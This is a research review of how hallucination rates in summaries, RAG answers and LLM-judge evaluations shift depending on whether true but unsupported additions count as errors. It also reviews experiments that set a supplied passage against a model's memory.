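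Cao and colleagues wanted a program that could tell true additions from false ones. Their method uses two probabilities for an entity *e*, where *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the source article:

```
p_prior(e)     = P(e | c)
p_posterior(e) = P(e | c, S)
```

With "Jean-Claude" hidden in the summary, a model trained to fill in blanks estimates how likely that name is, first without the article (the prior) and then with it (the posterior). If the entity is false, both probabilities tend to be low, because the article should provide little reason to expect it. A true entity often has a high posterior even when the article never mentions it. For example, an article about Mr Juncker and the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" likely without containing the name.

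To label a new entity, their classifier looks at the 20 labelled examples most similar to it in these probabilities and in whether the entity appears in the article. It was right about factuality for 91% of the entities in the test set, compared with 81% for a simple check that treats every entity missing from the article as false. The classifier is weakest on true additions, the class that matters most here. When it had to choose among supported, true addition and false addition, only 61% of the entities it called true additions were correctly labelled.

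To find where the additions came from, they also trained a second model of the same kind on CNN and Daily Mail stories and compared its probabilities with those of the model trained on BBC stories. Many of the true additions were likely under the BBC model but very unlikely under the other. BART had apparently learned them from other BBC stories in its training data, so they were parametric knowledge.

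Finally, they used the classifier to train a summarizer, penalizing entities in the training summaries that the classifier labeled false. With the milder of two penalties, the share of factual entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1% and the share of true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%, while the share of entities absent from the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%. This suggests that a model can learn to make fewer false additions without giving up the true ones. But the same classifier measured the shares of factual entities and true additions, so those gains may partly show that the summarizer learned to produce entities the classifier accepts. Two other automatic tools, which check whether the article supports the summary and weren't used in training, showed smaller improvements.

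### Answers based on retrieved text

The systems in the BBC studies had learned to imitate journalists who add things themselves. Retrieval-augmented generation is stricter, because the passages are supplied for the model to use. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions from three passages, described a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews, and summarized news. Two annotators marked the unsupported or contradicted spans in each of the 17,790 responses, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The annotators found at least one such span in 7,664 responses, or 43.1%.

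Some of these spans have an extra label, *implicit_true*, for information that is missing from the supplied text but "may be truthful". The examples are the name of a local officer and a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The phrase "may be truthful" suggests the label covers plausible claims as well as confirmed ones, so applying it isn't equivalent to checking claims by web search, as in the BBC studies.

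| Task | Responses with a marked span | Marked spans | Labelled *implicit_true* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 29.1% | 2,927 | 846 (28.9%) |
| Describing businesses | 68.6% | 9,290 | 907 (9.8%) |
| Summarizing news | 29.8% | 2,072 | 175 (8.4%) |
| All | 43.1% | 14,289 | 1,928 (13.5%) |

Niu and colleagues still count these spans as hallucinations, for two reasons. Models make many mistakes when they supply detailed facts, partly because their knowledge can be out of date, and developers of such applications usually tell models not to add facts without support. The second reason applies well to two of the tasks, because the prompt for questions told models to answer strictly from the passages and the prompt for businesses told them to use only the data provided. But the prompt for news only asked for a summary within a word limit, so a model that added a true fact there didn't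 break any instruction. The first reason is a good one for distrusting unsupported details in general, but a particular unsupported detail can still be true.

Without these spans, the 43.1% rate would fall to between 32.2% and 42.8%. One can only calculate limits because the published counts don't show how the spans are distributed over the responses. The rate would be 32.2% if each of the 1,928 spans were the only marked span in its response, since 1,928 responses would then become clean. It would be 42.8% if as many of the spans as possible shared a response with another error. Even then, for some models and tasks, fewer spans would remain than there were flagged responses, and adding up these shortfalls gives at least 43 clean responses.

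The limits are much closer together for models that make few errors. On the 989 questions, GPT-4 had 48 flagged answers with 51 marked spans, of which 15 were *implicit_true*. Removing those 15 leaves 36 spans, so at most 36 answers can stay flagged. At least 33 must stay flagged, because removing 15 spans can clear at most 15 answers. The rate therefore falls from 4.9% to between 3.3% and 3.6%. For GPT-3.5, it falls from 7.6% to between 4.2% and 5.7%.

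Over all three tasks, GPT-3.5 had 533 marked spans and GPT-4 had 485. Without the *implicit_true* spans, they had 434 and 436, so GPT-4's advantage disappears. The difference of two spans is too small to show that GPT-3.5 was better, and another scoring decision changes the comparison far more. In the business records, a blank field means the information is unknown, but models often read it as "no" and wrote, for example, that a bar had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as a hallucination and give it a separate label, which applies to 69 of GPT-3.5's spans and 209 of GPT-4's. Assuming no span has both labels, leaving these out as well reduces the totals to 365 for GPT-3.5 and 227 for GPT-4.

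The original annotators also missed some spans. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares their labels with a refined version of the annotation. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original has no marked spans while the refined version has at least one. Of the 3,540 added spans, only 286 are classed as "prior knowledge interference", where the model used its own knowledge in the answer, while 1,367 are unsupported generalizations, the largest group. The 43.1% is therefore probably too low as a strict rate, although most of the missed spans do not look like true facts from memory.

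### "Benign" additions in summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels hallucinations partly by how readers would react to them. An addition is *benign* if it is clearly missing from the passage but supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. It is *questionable* if people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination, as when "2 hours 45 minutes" becomes "almost 3 hours". Other hallucinations are *unwanted*. Annotators applied these labels to summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

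Annotators found the gray-area labels hard to apply. One passage names the director and writers of "Finding Dory" without saying what it is. When a summary called it a film, the annotators labelled the addition benign. Another passage gives the number of confirmed cases in China and elsewhere on 22 February 2020, and a summary calls them cases of "the disease". That is true and widely known, but the annotators labelled it unwanted because the passage doesn't mention a disease. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted classes alone. It fell to 0.58 when labels were sorted into three groups, with benign counted as consistent and questionable kept separate.

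Each summary received the worst label any annotator gave to any part of it. The table shows five of the ten models, with their ranks in parentheses.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
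| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% (6) | 70.5% (6) | 80.3% (6) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is almost 15 points lower than Phi-3-mini's if only unwanted hallucinations count, but 5 points higher if benign and questionable ones count too. In 21% of its summaries the worst problem was a benign addition, compared with 5% for Phi-3-mini. Someone choosing between the two models would first have to decide whether benign additions are a problem.

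To avoid spending people's time on obvious cases, Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, so these are not rates for ordinary summaries. The sample is also small. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/61, which suggests 61 summaries per model, so a single summary would move a rate by 1.6 points.

Under the worst-label rule, a single annotator can decide a summary's label even when the others disagree. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, instead used the most severe label that a majority of annotators supported. By this rule, 396 of 750 summaries are unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent. The strict error rate is 72.9%, which falls to 61.7% if benign additions are allowed and to 52.8% if questionable ones are allowed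 as well. When Tamber and colleagues tested automatic detectors, they left out the questionable and benign groups as too ambiguous. Leaving them out of the hallucination rate would make it 396 out of 599, or 66.1%.

### What makes the drop large or small

The last column below gives the share of strict errors that disappears when true or benign additions are allowed.

| Outputs | Unit | Strict rate | Rate with additions allowed | Errors removed |
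|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, Maynez and colleagues | summary | 75.3% | 72.7% | 3% |
| BERTS2S, Maynez and colleagues | summary | 73.1% | 65.3% | 11% |
| BART, Cao and colleagues | entity | 32.3% | 16.8% | 48% |
| Six models, Niu and colleagues | response | 43.1% | 32.2% to 42.8% | 1% to 25% |
| Ten models, Tamber and colleagues | summary | 72.9% | 61.7% | 15% |

The one study that counts individual entities has by far the largest drop. The others label whole summaries or responses, so other errors can hide the effect of allowing a true addition, as they did in the note about Curie. A true addition is rarely the only fault in an output when models make many errors. As models make fewer, true additions may be the only fault in a larger share of flagged outputs, as the GPT-4 answers already suggest. If so, the choice of rule would matter more for better models, even when they add fewer things.

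### Models from 2025 and 2026

No known study of models released in 2026 had people check the same outputs for both support and truth. The closest human-labelled count for a 2025 model is Ding and colleagues' result for GPT-5, described earlier. A strict scorer would count about 22% of GPT-5's summary sentences as errors, while one who accepts the undecided group would count 6%, so almost three quarters of the strict errors depend on how that group is scored. This fits the idea that the choice of scoring rule matters more as models improve, but it is one model's result on one task.

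*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of claims labelled both for support and for truth. The claims come only from small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered 76 questions with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim, and people reviewed those it had called false or unverifiable. The final dataset leaves out the claims that stayed unverifiable.

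In their quality check, the automatic labeller was right about 90% of the time when it labelled a claim true, but only about 40% of the time when it labelled a claim false or unverifiable. A fully automatic recount with this labeller would therefore have rejected many true additions and made the drop in the hallucination rate look smaller than it was. Human review raised the overall accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91% for one of the models.

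*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five language models on several datasets. On SciNews, the human summaries score below the models' average when a program checks them only against the source, but they recover when it can also use outside knowledge. Older human checks found the same pattern with the BBC journalists, although in this study no person checked the claims one by one. In *ReLay* (2026), which covers plain-language summaries of medical research, a language model sorts the claims into those that restate the source and those that add an explanation. It checks the restatements against the source and the explanations against PubMed, a database of medical literature. Three medical annotators checked 77 claims, and the automatic verdict matched their majority for 91%.

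In *Faithful by Design* (2026), human annotators rated 51 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, scoring unsupported claims separately from factual accuracy. Unsupported claims received the worst average score, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. These averages don't measure how many of the unsupported claims were true, which would matter to a patient reading about a trial.

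Strict counts also depend on human labels, which can miss unfaithful sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries from four benchmarks that annotators had labelled as faithful overall. Five language models all flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the benchmark. A person checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences against the source and found 61 unfaithful. People who give one verdict on a whole summary evidently miss some unfaithful sentences, and a plausible addition seems easy to miss. If that is what they missed, the older studies underestimate how far rates move when true additions are allowed.

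## Do automated judges apply the rule they are given?

People made most of the labels behind these rates. Checking claims by hand is slow, so developers often give the work to an automated judge and write the scoring rule into its prompt. The score then has its stated meaning only if the judge follows that rule. When a claim is true but absent from the evidence, the judge can fail it under a rule that accepts such claims or pass it under a rule that rejects them.

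### The same 900 answers under two prompts

Valjakka and colleagues compared seven judges on answers to short factual questions. They drew 300 questions from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 answers.

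One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the factual-correctness rule, starting from the datasets' short reference answers. Based on the published rates, the annotator failed 401 answers and passed 499. A passing answer wasn't necessarily useful, since "I am not sure" also passes. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%).

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

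```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here *p_e* is the share of items on which two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions, and *p_o* is the share on which they actually agree. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the two annotators, *p_e* is about 50% and kappa is 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879.

The judges labelled the same answers under two main prompts. The strict prompt defines a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and forbids outside knowledge. The factual prompt counts only contradictions and false specific details as hallucinations. It explicitly excludes correct details that are missing from the reference, and it includes a short series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer. The table gives each judge's kappa with the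 first annotator for the answers by Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306, 0.240, 0.021 | 0.779, 0.766, 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530, 0.498, 0.194 | 0.756, 0.770, 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536, 0.592, 0.389 | 0.655, 0.686, 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712, 0.740, 0.693 | 0.764, 0.764, 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567, 0.463, 0.378 | 0.591, 0.623, 0.496 |
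| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313, 0.376, 0.213 | 0.483, 0.607, 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370, 0.227, 0.278 | 0.303, 0.470, 0.218 |

With the factual prompt, six of the seven judges agree more with the annotator on all three sets of answers. The increase is largest for GPT-5.4 and very small for Claude Opus 4.7. The seventh judge, Llama-3-8B, agrees less with the annotator on its own answers and on Mistral-7B's.

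GPT-5.4 was very consistent, though its kappa of 0.021 is close to what random labelling would produce. Valjakka and colleagues report each judge's *bias*, its hallucination rate minus the annotator's. For GPT-5.4 under the strict prompt on Mistral-7B's answers, the bias is 48 percentage points. The annotator failed 51% of these answers, so GPT-5.4 failed 99%. A judge that fails nearly every answer, regardless of content, will agree with the annotator on about half of them, and kappa is near zero because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

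The same calculation gives the hallucination rate that each labeller would report for each answering model.

| Labels by | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
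| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

GPT-5.4's strict labels roughly double the rates but leave the three models in the annotator's order. All four commercial judges produce that order under both prompts, so a leaderboard that published only ranks would look the same under either rule, at least for these three models. The gaps between models do change, however. Gemma-2-9B leads Llama-3-8B by 6.7 points according to the annotator, but by 1.7 points, or five answers, according to GPT-5.4's strict labels. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the factual prompt makes Mistral-7B look the most accurate of the three, although the annotator found it the least accurate.

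### Which judge obeyed the strict prompt?

The annotator applied the factual rule, so a judge that follows the strict prompt should disagree with the annotator about every correct answer that adds something true but absent from the evidence. Valjakka and colleagues call the judge's labels for such answers false positives, and they state that they mean false by the factual rule. GPT-5.4's kappa may be low simply because it followed the strict prompt.

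Claude Opus 4.7 probably applied something close to the factual rule under both prompts. Its strict labels fail 84 of the 499 answers that the annotator passed, while GPT-5.4's fail 381. Both judges had the same prompt, answers and reference answers. Most of the reference answers are only a few words long, and few chatbot answers are that short, so a judge applying the strict rule should fail a large share of them. If so, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best agreement in the strict column even though it followed the strict instruction least.

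There are at least two possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 may have checked only the part of each answer that responds to the question, or it may have recognized the additions as true and accepted them despite being told not to use outside knowledge. Under the strict prompt, it still rejected 358 of the 401 answers that the annotator rejected, slightly more than the 343 under the factual prompt. That fits the second explanation a little better, because a judge that ignored additions would also miss false ones. But we don't know how many of the 401 were wrong only in an addition, and Valjakka and colleagues don't determine the cause. They also have no human labels made under the strict rule, which are needed to measure directly how well the judge followed it.

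### What the factual prompt costs

All seven judges miss more of the answers that the annotator failed under the factual prompt than under the strict one. GPT-5.4 misses 47 instead of 4, although it wrongly fails 76 answers instead of 381.

This is expected, because a judge can fail an invented date under the strict rule without knowing the real one, but under the factual rule it has to know that the date is wrong. The annotators could search the web, while the judges apparently had only their parametric knowledge. Some of the gap between judge and annotator under the factual prompt may therefore come from missing knowledge rather than from misreading the rule.

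In an extreme case, Llama-3-8B misses 260 of the 401 failed answers under the factual prompt, compared with 108 under the strict prompt. Yet it and the other six judges had all correctly judged six simple test cases from Valjakka and colleagues, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one. Passing a few clear examples evidently does little to predict how a small judge will handle real answers.

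Longer answers are also harder to judge. Under the factual prompt, the three best judges disagree with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The experiment cut off 258 of the 900 answers at a length limit, and agreement on these is lower still. On the cut-off answers, GPT-5.4's agreement with the first annotator falls from 0.79 to 0.56, while the second annotator's falls only from 0.83 to 0.75. Summaries and answers based on retrieved text are often longer than 96 tokens, so an agreement figure from short answers may be too high for them.

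### The rule or the length of the prompt?

The factual prompt is much longer than the strict one, and its series of questions might have helped regardless of the rule. To separate the effect of the format from that of the rule, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a strict prompt in the long format and a factual prompt in the short one. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers under each of the four prompts. The table shows its kappa with the annotator, followed by the share of answers the annotator passed that it wrongly failed.

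| Rule | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.409 (53%) | 0.305 (64%) |
| Factual | 0.714 (12%) | 0.739 (11%) |

Switching to the factual rule raises kappa by 0.305 in the short format and by 0.434 in the long one. Under the factual rule, switching from the short format to the long one adds only 0.025, which could be chance. The short factual prompt gets nearly all of the improvement with a two-sentence definition, one sentence of which says that absent information is not a hallucination if it is true. An even longer factual prompt, with a special case for references such as "unknown", didn't reliably improve on the ordinary one.

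Under the strict rule, the long format *lowers* agreement by 0.104, which I take as a sign that the judge is following the rule more closely. The short definition is slightly ambiguous because "not" could apply to "contradicted" as well as to "supported". The long version removes this ambiguity and includes a separate question about added claims. A judge with clearer strict instructions should fail more true additions, and so agree less with an annotator who accepts them.

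Valjakka and colleagues also removed the elaborations from the answers and ran the judge again with the strict prompt. Among answers that the annotator had passed, the share that the judge failed fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Forty-five answers changed from fail to pass, and four changed from pass to fail. These figures imply a sample of 138 answers, of which the judge failed 73 before the edit and 32 after it.

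This is the most direct evidence that true additions cause much of the disagreement, since the question and the reference stayed the same. They don't cause all of it, because 28 of the 73 answers that failed at first still failed without their elaborations. Some may have kept a detail that the editing missed, or used words that the judge didn't accept as a paraphrase, but we can't tell which from the totals.

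### Checkers without a judge

A natural language inference model can't be given a scoring rule in a prompt. Valjakka and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters, with the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and counted an answer as hallucinated if its probability of entailment was below 0.5. This method classified 95% to 96% of the answers from each of the three answering models as hallucinated, including 468 of the 499 that the annotator had passed. Its kappa with the annotator was between 0.025 and 0.053.

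This looks like strict support applied with no leniency, and it is some evidence that GPT-5.4 was closer to the strict rule than Claude Opus 4.7 was. But part of the result may come from the set-up. If the premise was only the reference, as the description suggests, the model had to decide whether "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris". Without the question, the word "Paris" entails hardly anything. The 95% is therefore an uncertain estimate of how much a careful strict reader would fail.

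Tuning the cut-off on the human labels raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395, still well below that of the commercial judges under the factual prompt. The best cut-off was 0.01 for all three models, so an answer failed only if the entailment model assigned almost no probability to the reference entailing it.

The word-overlap measure ROUGE-L had a similar problem. The cut-offs that agreed best with the annotator were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, and the lowest was for Mistral-7B, whose answers are longer. A cut-off of 0.3 would therefore partly test how short an answer is. Even at these best cut-offs, ROUGE-L reached a kappa of only 0.403 to 0.483, and most of its errors were false answers that it accepted.

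### An answer key is not supplied evidence

The answering models in this experiment saw only the question. The reference was a short gold answer that they were not given as evidence, so their answers could not be faithful or unfaithful to it in the way a summary can be to an article. Valjakka and colleagues treat the strict labels as measurement error because it makes little sense to fail a model for going beyond a text it has never seen.

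We therefore can't infer from the 99% how often a judge would fail answers written from a document. A document of several hundred words supports far more of what a model might say than a one- or two-word reference does. The prompt for a grounded task may also forbid additions, in which case a judge should fail even true ones.

The sensitivity to wording probably does carry over. One sentence about absent claims changed about 30% of GPT-5-mini's labels, and two leading models applied the same strict prompt very differently. The commercial judges agree well with one another under the factual prompt, with kappas from 0.719 to 0.879, but judges could agree just as well under a rule that nobody intended. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking a judge against a small set of human labels made under the benchmark's intended rule. But their own set covers only English, its main labels come from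 one annotator, and there is no record of how often that annotator needed outside sources.

### When the judge already knows the fact

In grounded evaluation, the opposite error is more worrying. A judge given a strict rule may pass a true claim that is missing from the document because it learned the fact in training. In the note about Marie Curie, the strict error rate was 40%. If the judge passes both her birth in Warsaw and her 1911 chemistry prize this way, it will report 20%, which is the factual-correctness error rate mislabeled as strict support. If it learned about the prize but not about Warsaw, it will report 30%. The score then depends on how famous the added facts are.

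Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a test set for this problem from news summaries that earlier annotators had found correct. To make a true addition, they took a person, place or other entity in a summary and added its short description from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, if a summary mentions a hospital in Belfast, they might add "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article. To make a false addition, they used a randomly chosen description of something else. Of the 1,336 summaries, about a third have a true addition, a third have a false one and a third have none.

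The judge had to sort each summary into one of these three classes, using the article to decide whether the summary was faithful and its own knowledge to decide whether any addition was true. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.461 on F1, which combines how many of a judge's labels are right with how many cases of each class it finds. Random guessing scored 0.319. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score only to 0.464, and it wrongly labeled more of the true additions "no hallucination" than before.

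True additions were the main obstacle, while most methods were good at spotting false ones. The article contains neither kind, so a judge that checked additions only against the article should do about equally well on both. If it catches "a city in America" but passes "a city of the United Kingdom", its knowledge of the world has probably affected its judgment of whether the article supports the addition. A random description can also clash with the article, though, for instance by calling a politician a river, and the judge could detect that without outside knowledge.

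Qi and colleagues then read 30 of the errors that GPT-4o made when it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them (63.3%), it had labelled the summary "no hallucination". They attribute these errors to the judge either relying on its own knowledge or treating the added words as if they came from the article. They don't count the two causes separately, so at most 19 of the 30 errors came from accepting a claim because it matched the judge's own knowledge. In another nine, GPT-4o called a true addition false for lack of evidence. In the last two, the reasoning and the final label didn't match.

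The effect of these errors depends on the scoring rule. Passing a true addition doesn't affect the error rate under factual correctness, but it makes a strict error rate too low and leaves the claim out of the separate-label count. If the judge calls a true addition false, the factual error rate is too high, while the strict rate is unchanged because the claim counts as an error anyway.

Splitting the task into two steps helped. In the most successful method, the judge first looked for support in the article alone, and only then sought background knowledge about whatever was missing. This corrected 11 of the 19 errors and raised GPT-4o's overall score to 0.501. However, getting better at true additions made the judge worse at the other two classes. When Qi and colleagues let a judge keep searching until it reached a definite verdict, it tended to overcorrect.

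The background knowledge in this method was also not always independent of the judge. An existing tool that searches Wikipedia had found relevant text for only 55.2% of the entities, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the descriptions. When GPT-4o was also the judge, the method apparently gave the model its own parametric knowledge back as text. When they took the background knowledge from Wikidata instead, the score of a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B, fell from 0.464 to 0.313.

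A larger judge didn't solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion version did no better. Qi and colleagues suspect that knowledge bias is stronger in larger models. This is plausible, because a model that knows more facts will recognize more additions as true, but 30 errors by one model can't establish it. All the additions also have the same form, a short description after a name, which judges may overlook more easily than a new sentence. The judges in this study are old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform.

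### A prompt and a formula that disagree

Sometimes the judge has no single rule to obey. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared six ways of detecting hallucinations in 600 answers by four small open models. In one of them, a judge splits an answer into claims and scores it by the share that are supported:

```
Faith = |claims supported by the question and its context| / |all claims|
```

The hallucination score is 1 − Faith. The formula uses only the question and the context, so as written it is a strict-support metric much like Ragas. But according to Cherif, the prompt has the judge check each claim against the context "and general knowledge", so a claim that is true but absent from the context counts as supported.

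The formula gives the Curie note a hallucination score of 0.4, but a judge that follows the prompt and has the relevant historical knowledge would give it 0.2. The description also has no rule for scoring a claim that the context supports but general knowledge refutes, such as a date copied from a misprint.

HalluScan takes its questions from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The mixed rule probably arose because TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge don't come with a passage for each question, so a judge limited to the context would have had almost nothing to check against. General knowledge is a sensible standard for those questions, but the scores then measure truth, and calling them "faithfulness" hides the change of rule.

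The scores can't show which standard the judge used. Cherif measures each detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. The judge reached 0.510, and only after Cherif reversed its scores because they tended to be slightly higher for correct answers. It gave nearly the same score to every answer, so it did not effectively apply either rule to these 600 answers.

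## What do experiments that set context against memory show?

An answering model's knowledge can affect its answers, just as a judge's can affect its verdicts. If the model's parametric knowledge, or memory, agrees with the supplied evidence, researchers can't tell from its answer which of the two it used. They therefore create *knowledge conflicts*, in which the evidence and the model's memory give different answers.

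### The standard design

The usual experiment has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any documents and record its answer.
2. Add a passage that gives a different answer.
3. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the passage's answer, its earlier answer or something else.

For example, a model may answer that Marie Curie received the physics prize in 1903, and then read a passage that gives the year as 1905. It has followed the context if it now answers 1905, and kept its answer from memory if it repeats 1903.

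Many studies report a *memorization ratio*, which comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

```
M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)
```

Here *p_o* is the share of cases in which the model gives its original answer, and *p_s* is the share in which it gives the passage's answer. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither. If a model gives its original answer in 20% of cases, the passage's answer in 50% and something else in 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

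The usual scoring treats the passage as correct by definition. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) states that an accurate model should give the answer in the altered passage and disregard the one it learned in training. A model that answers 1903 despite the misprint is right about Curie but counts as unfaithful. When the passage is the reference, this answer fails under both the strict and factual rules. The two rules differ only on claims absent from the passage, which conflict experiments aren't designed to test.

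Whether a model *should* follow the passage depends on the situation. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina were football world champions. If the prompt reports that Spain beat them in the 2026 final, the model should use the new information. But developers also want models to resist false statements that an attacker plants in a prompt.

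### Swapped names, fluent passages and real documents

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by altering real passages. For questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, they replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer, usually of the same type. In one example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers that the country fought Germany.

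Longpre and colleagues' main models were versions of T5, an early text generator, trained to answer questions from either Natural Questions or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They didn't first ask the model those questions without documents.

The model trained on Natural Questions gave its original answer up to 20% of the time, and the one trained on NewsQA up to 75%, depending on the test questions. Original answers were most common on familiar questions. For Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training data, but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers never appeared there. Much of the apparent preference for memory was therefore repetition of answers learned for particular questions. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio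 on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Many answers matched neither source. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers from the same-type swaps and found that the model had made up 19. For instance, when an altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". The memorization ratio excludes such answers, although they are errors under every rule that requires support or truth.

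Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a text left clues to the original names. If London replaces Washington in a sentence about the American capital, the sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions and give background for each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer, and a natural language inference model checked that it did. Xie and colleagues also showed each model its own background text as evidence and dropped the question if the model changed its answer, since that suggested it didn't hold the answer firmly. In the final test, each model chose among its answer from memory, the passage's answer and "Uncertain".

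The models often kept their memory answers when the passages had swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but these models mostly switched when the passages were fluent. When two fluent passages opposed memory, the memorization ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. It ranged from 2.6% to 44.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, so some models still kept their memory answers fairly often.

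Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer from memory despite a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't strongly and directly conflict with the answer. In the second kind of case, the passage may not have ruled out the model's answer, so the model may not have ignored any evidence.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual setup by taking questions that a model answered wrongly from memory and supplying a real document with the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the document correctly gave cholera. Across six datasets, the three main models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, but they sometimes switched to a different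 wrong answer. Llama2-7B did so in 21% of cases on average, and gave the right answer in 77%.

A model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if the document mentioned that answer. One document named Coldplay as the main act of a Super Bowl halftime show, with Beyoncé as a guest, and the model still named Beyoncé as the main performer. Kortukov and colleagues then added the model's wrong answers to the prompts, after the words "Unrelated text". With this addition, Llama2-7B kept 12.5% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%.

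To remove cases without a conflict, they dropped wrong answers that the document entailed. An answer that the document neither entailed nor contradicted could therefore stay in the dataset and count as a conflict.

### Why the rates differ so widely

| Study | Passage | Answer in memory | Memory answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | real, with the answer swapped | correct | up to 20% or up to 75%, by training set |
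| Xie and colleagues | two fluent passages by ChatGPT | correct or wrong | 1.7% to 44.9% |
| Kortukov and colleagues | real and true | wrong | 0.1% to 6.2% |

The rates in the second row leave out "Uncertain" answers, while the others are shares of all answers.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers made the passages. The best evidence is Xie and colleagues' comparison of swapped and fluent passages on the same models. Fouilhé and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in 31 open models. Their initial prompts gave a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for Poland's capital. When they replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, every model became more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

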